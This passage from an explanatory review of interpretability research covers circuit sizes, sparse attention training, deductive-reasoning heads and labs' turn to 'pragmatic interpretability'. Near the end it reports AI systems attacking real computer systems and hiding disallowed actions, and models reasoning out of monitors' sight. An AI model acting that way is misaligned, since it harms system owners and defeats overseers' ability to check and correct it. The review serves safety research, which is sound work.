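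Some of the counts also depend heavily on the prompts. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the facts that all the Pythia models recall, but only four on the larger set that it recalls itself. Venkatesh argues that such shifts are typical of Pythia and that Qwen2.5 is stable across both sets. Venkatesh also claims that factual recall collapses to a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. However, the paper lists eight removals for the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the text and one in the table, so the counts don't clearly support a sudden change.

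The study's largest models have about a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters. Its results are a reason to compare attention designs under controlled conditions, but not to expect small circuits in frontier models. Ainslie and colleagues showed in 2023 how to train a grouped-query model from the weights of an ordinary multi-head model, so the two versions in such a comparison could at least start from the same model.

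### Training a model to use fewer heads

Researchers can also change a model so that its circuits become smaller. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to every pair of tokens in every head. The gate is either open or closed, and the model multiplies the attention weight by it:

$$r_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

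The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the match between query and key into a probability. A closed gate lets nothing through, whereas the weights from an ordinary softmax are never exactly zero, so many tiny ones can still add up.

The goal of training is then to keep as few gates open as possible while holding the model's loss on ordinary text below a chosen limit. Training puts more weight on predicting the text when the loss is above the limit, and more on closing gates when it is below.

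| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss for the sparse model | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Share of gates open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target losses. The targets were slightly worse than the original losses, although the paper describes this as keeping the original loss. The targets correspond to a perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) about 2% higher for GPT-2 small and 4% higher for OLMo. The sparse OLMo largely kept the original's performance on standard benchmarks.

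To measure the circuits, the researchers ranked heads by activation patching and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task where GPT-2 small must copy a sequence of letters, the sparse model needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61. The 9 heads also had cleaner attention patterns, in which each token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

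The gain was smaller on other tasks. The sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads on indirect objects and date ranges in GPT-2 small, and on longer indirect-object prompts and Python documentation in OLMo. They had 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Sparse training therefore simplifies the connections between heads more than it reduces the number of heads that matter.

The researchers also drew attribution graphs for both versions of GPT-2 small, but not for OLMo, because training a cross-layer transcoder for it would have taken too much compute. For each edge between two features, they found the heads that carry 90% of its effect. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Finding the heads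 that carry a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours, because the software can skip every closed gate.

The sparse model's circuits only partly match the original's. On the indirect-object and date-range tasks, about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2 small. Individual links between tokens overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers expected this because they want training to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways. A developer who wants to rely on an explanation based on the sparse model's circuits would therefore have to deploy the sparse model.

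The training could be feasible for a larger model. If training time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, it would take about 140 days on one H100 for Chinchilla, compared with about 87 days for a single position-by-position patching sweep on one long prompt pair. However, no one has shown that the loss would stay as close to the original model's at that size.

### Heads that guide deductive reasoning

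Most circuit studies explain a single predicted token, but current models often write out many steps before they answer. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) looks for the heads that guide such a chain of steps in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-4, which is usually listed as having 14 billion parameters. Each problem gives the model some facts, such as A and F, and rules for deriving new facts. The model has to work out whether a conclusion follows, writing every step in a fixed symbolic format that it learns from solved examples.

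Patching heads for every token of a long answer would multiply the computation needed for a sweep, so the researchers first looked for tokens that the models assigned a probability below 0.8. Most other tokens only followed the format or were obvious from the previous ones. The uncertain tokens mainly involved choosing which fact to use next, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply.

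For each choice, Nguyen and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in the fact or rule determining that choice. They copied each head's clean output into the counterfactual run and measured how much the probability of the right token increased. They also changed the solved examples in some prompts to find the heads that pick up the order of the rule search in those examples. They used path patching only among the top-scoring heads.

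In all four models, the heads that read facts and rules were in earlier layers than the heads that made the choices. Choosing a rule depended on very few heads. In Llama-3.1, copying the output of a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points, and the largest increases in the Qwen models exceeded 12 points. Other heads had several functions. For example, three heads in layers 10 and 11 of Llama-3.1 read facts, rules and the conditions of rules.

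The researchers then set the outputs of the top heads for all three choices to zero, which removed about 3% of each model's heads. On the researchers' own problems, the share of correct reasoning steps fell to nearly zero, while removing the same number of heads at random did much less damage. Removing the top heads also hurt performance on two existing benchmarks of logical reasoning. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% on one with two possible answers and to 29.2% on one with three, both close to chance. The models still wrote in the right format, but their reasoning steps no longer made sense.

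Nguyen and colleagues decided in advance how many heads to remove, so the 3% figure doesn't measure the circuit's size. They took the top five heads for each of six roles (eight per role in Phi-4), which makes at most 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1. The experiment shows that these heads are necessary, but only a faithfulness test could show that they are sufficient. The researchers also left out the MLPs.

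The heads are also not specific to deduction. Removing all of them lowered MMLU scores clearly more than removing random heads did, although the paper's introduction calls the decline slight. Some of the heads probably have more general functions, such as finding relevant text in the prompt. The study shows that head-level patching can identify important parts of multi-step reasoning in models of this size, at least when the steps have a fixed format. Matching prompts would be much harder to construct for ordinary written reasoning, which has no such format.

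### The laboratories' change of priorities

Two laboratories that developed many of these methods have since moved away from trying to explain whole mechanisms. On 1 December 2025, Smith (2025), with Nanda and six others, announced in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now works on problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well and that especially suit its skills. Conmy, who worked on ACDC, and Kramár, who worked on AtP\*, were among the post's co-authors.

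Nanda explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team wanted to base its work on proxy tasks, which are empirically testable tasks on today's models that stand in for critical safety problems. He was influenced by Anthropic's case study on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being evaluated.

Anthropic described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and had started research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

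Lindsey's reasons are about present needs in safety work:

- Researchers may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write, because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants better methods for monitoring internal activations directly.
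- Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators need to find out why, and this often depends on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of its situation influenced its decision.

None of this concerns the compute needed for circuit analysis, so the change is not evidence that testing heads had come to require too much compute. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's guide to the field, explains the field's wider shift differently. According to the guide, methods that had worked on simplified models failed on real ones, and learned features turned out to be vaguer than researchers had thought and generally no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. These disappointments mostly involved learned features, not attention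 heads.

Circuits still have a role under the new priorities. A monitor that reads activations can detect, for example, that a model is planning to hide something, but it doesn't show what caused the plan. Finding the cause requires intervening on the model, and activation patching is a direct way to do that. But this may only require patching whole layers or a few features, not tracing a complete circuit of heads. Explaining mechanisms would matter more if it let researchers predict how a model will behave in untested situations. Lieberum and colleagues wanted such explanations, but their account of the correct letter heads was only partly successful.

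*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. If that is right, networks are much less tangled than the field had believed, and reverse-engineering them is more realistic. thezvi considers the work important but thinks some of the reaction was exaggerated, and doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon.

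The claim is also about neurons, which act on one token position at a time. Researchers would still have to explain how attention heads move information between positions, though readable neurons could help by showing what the heads read and write.
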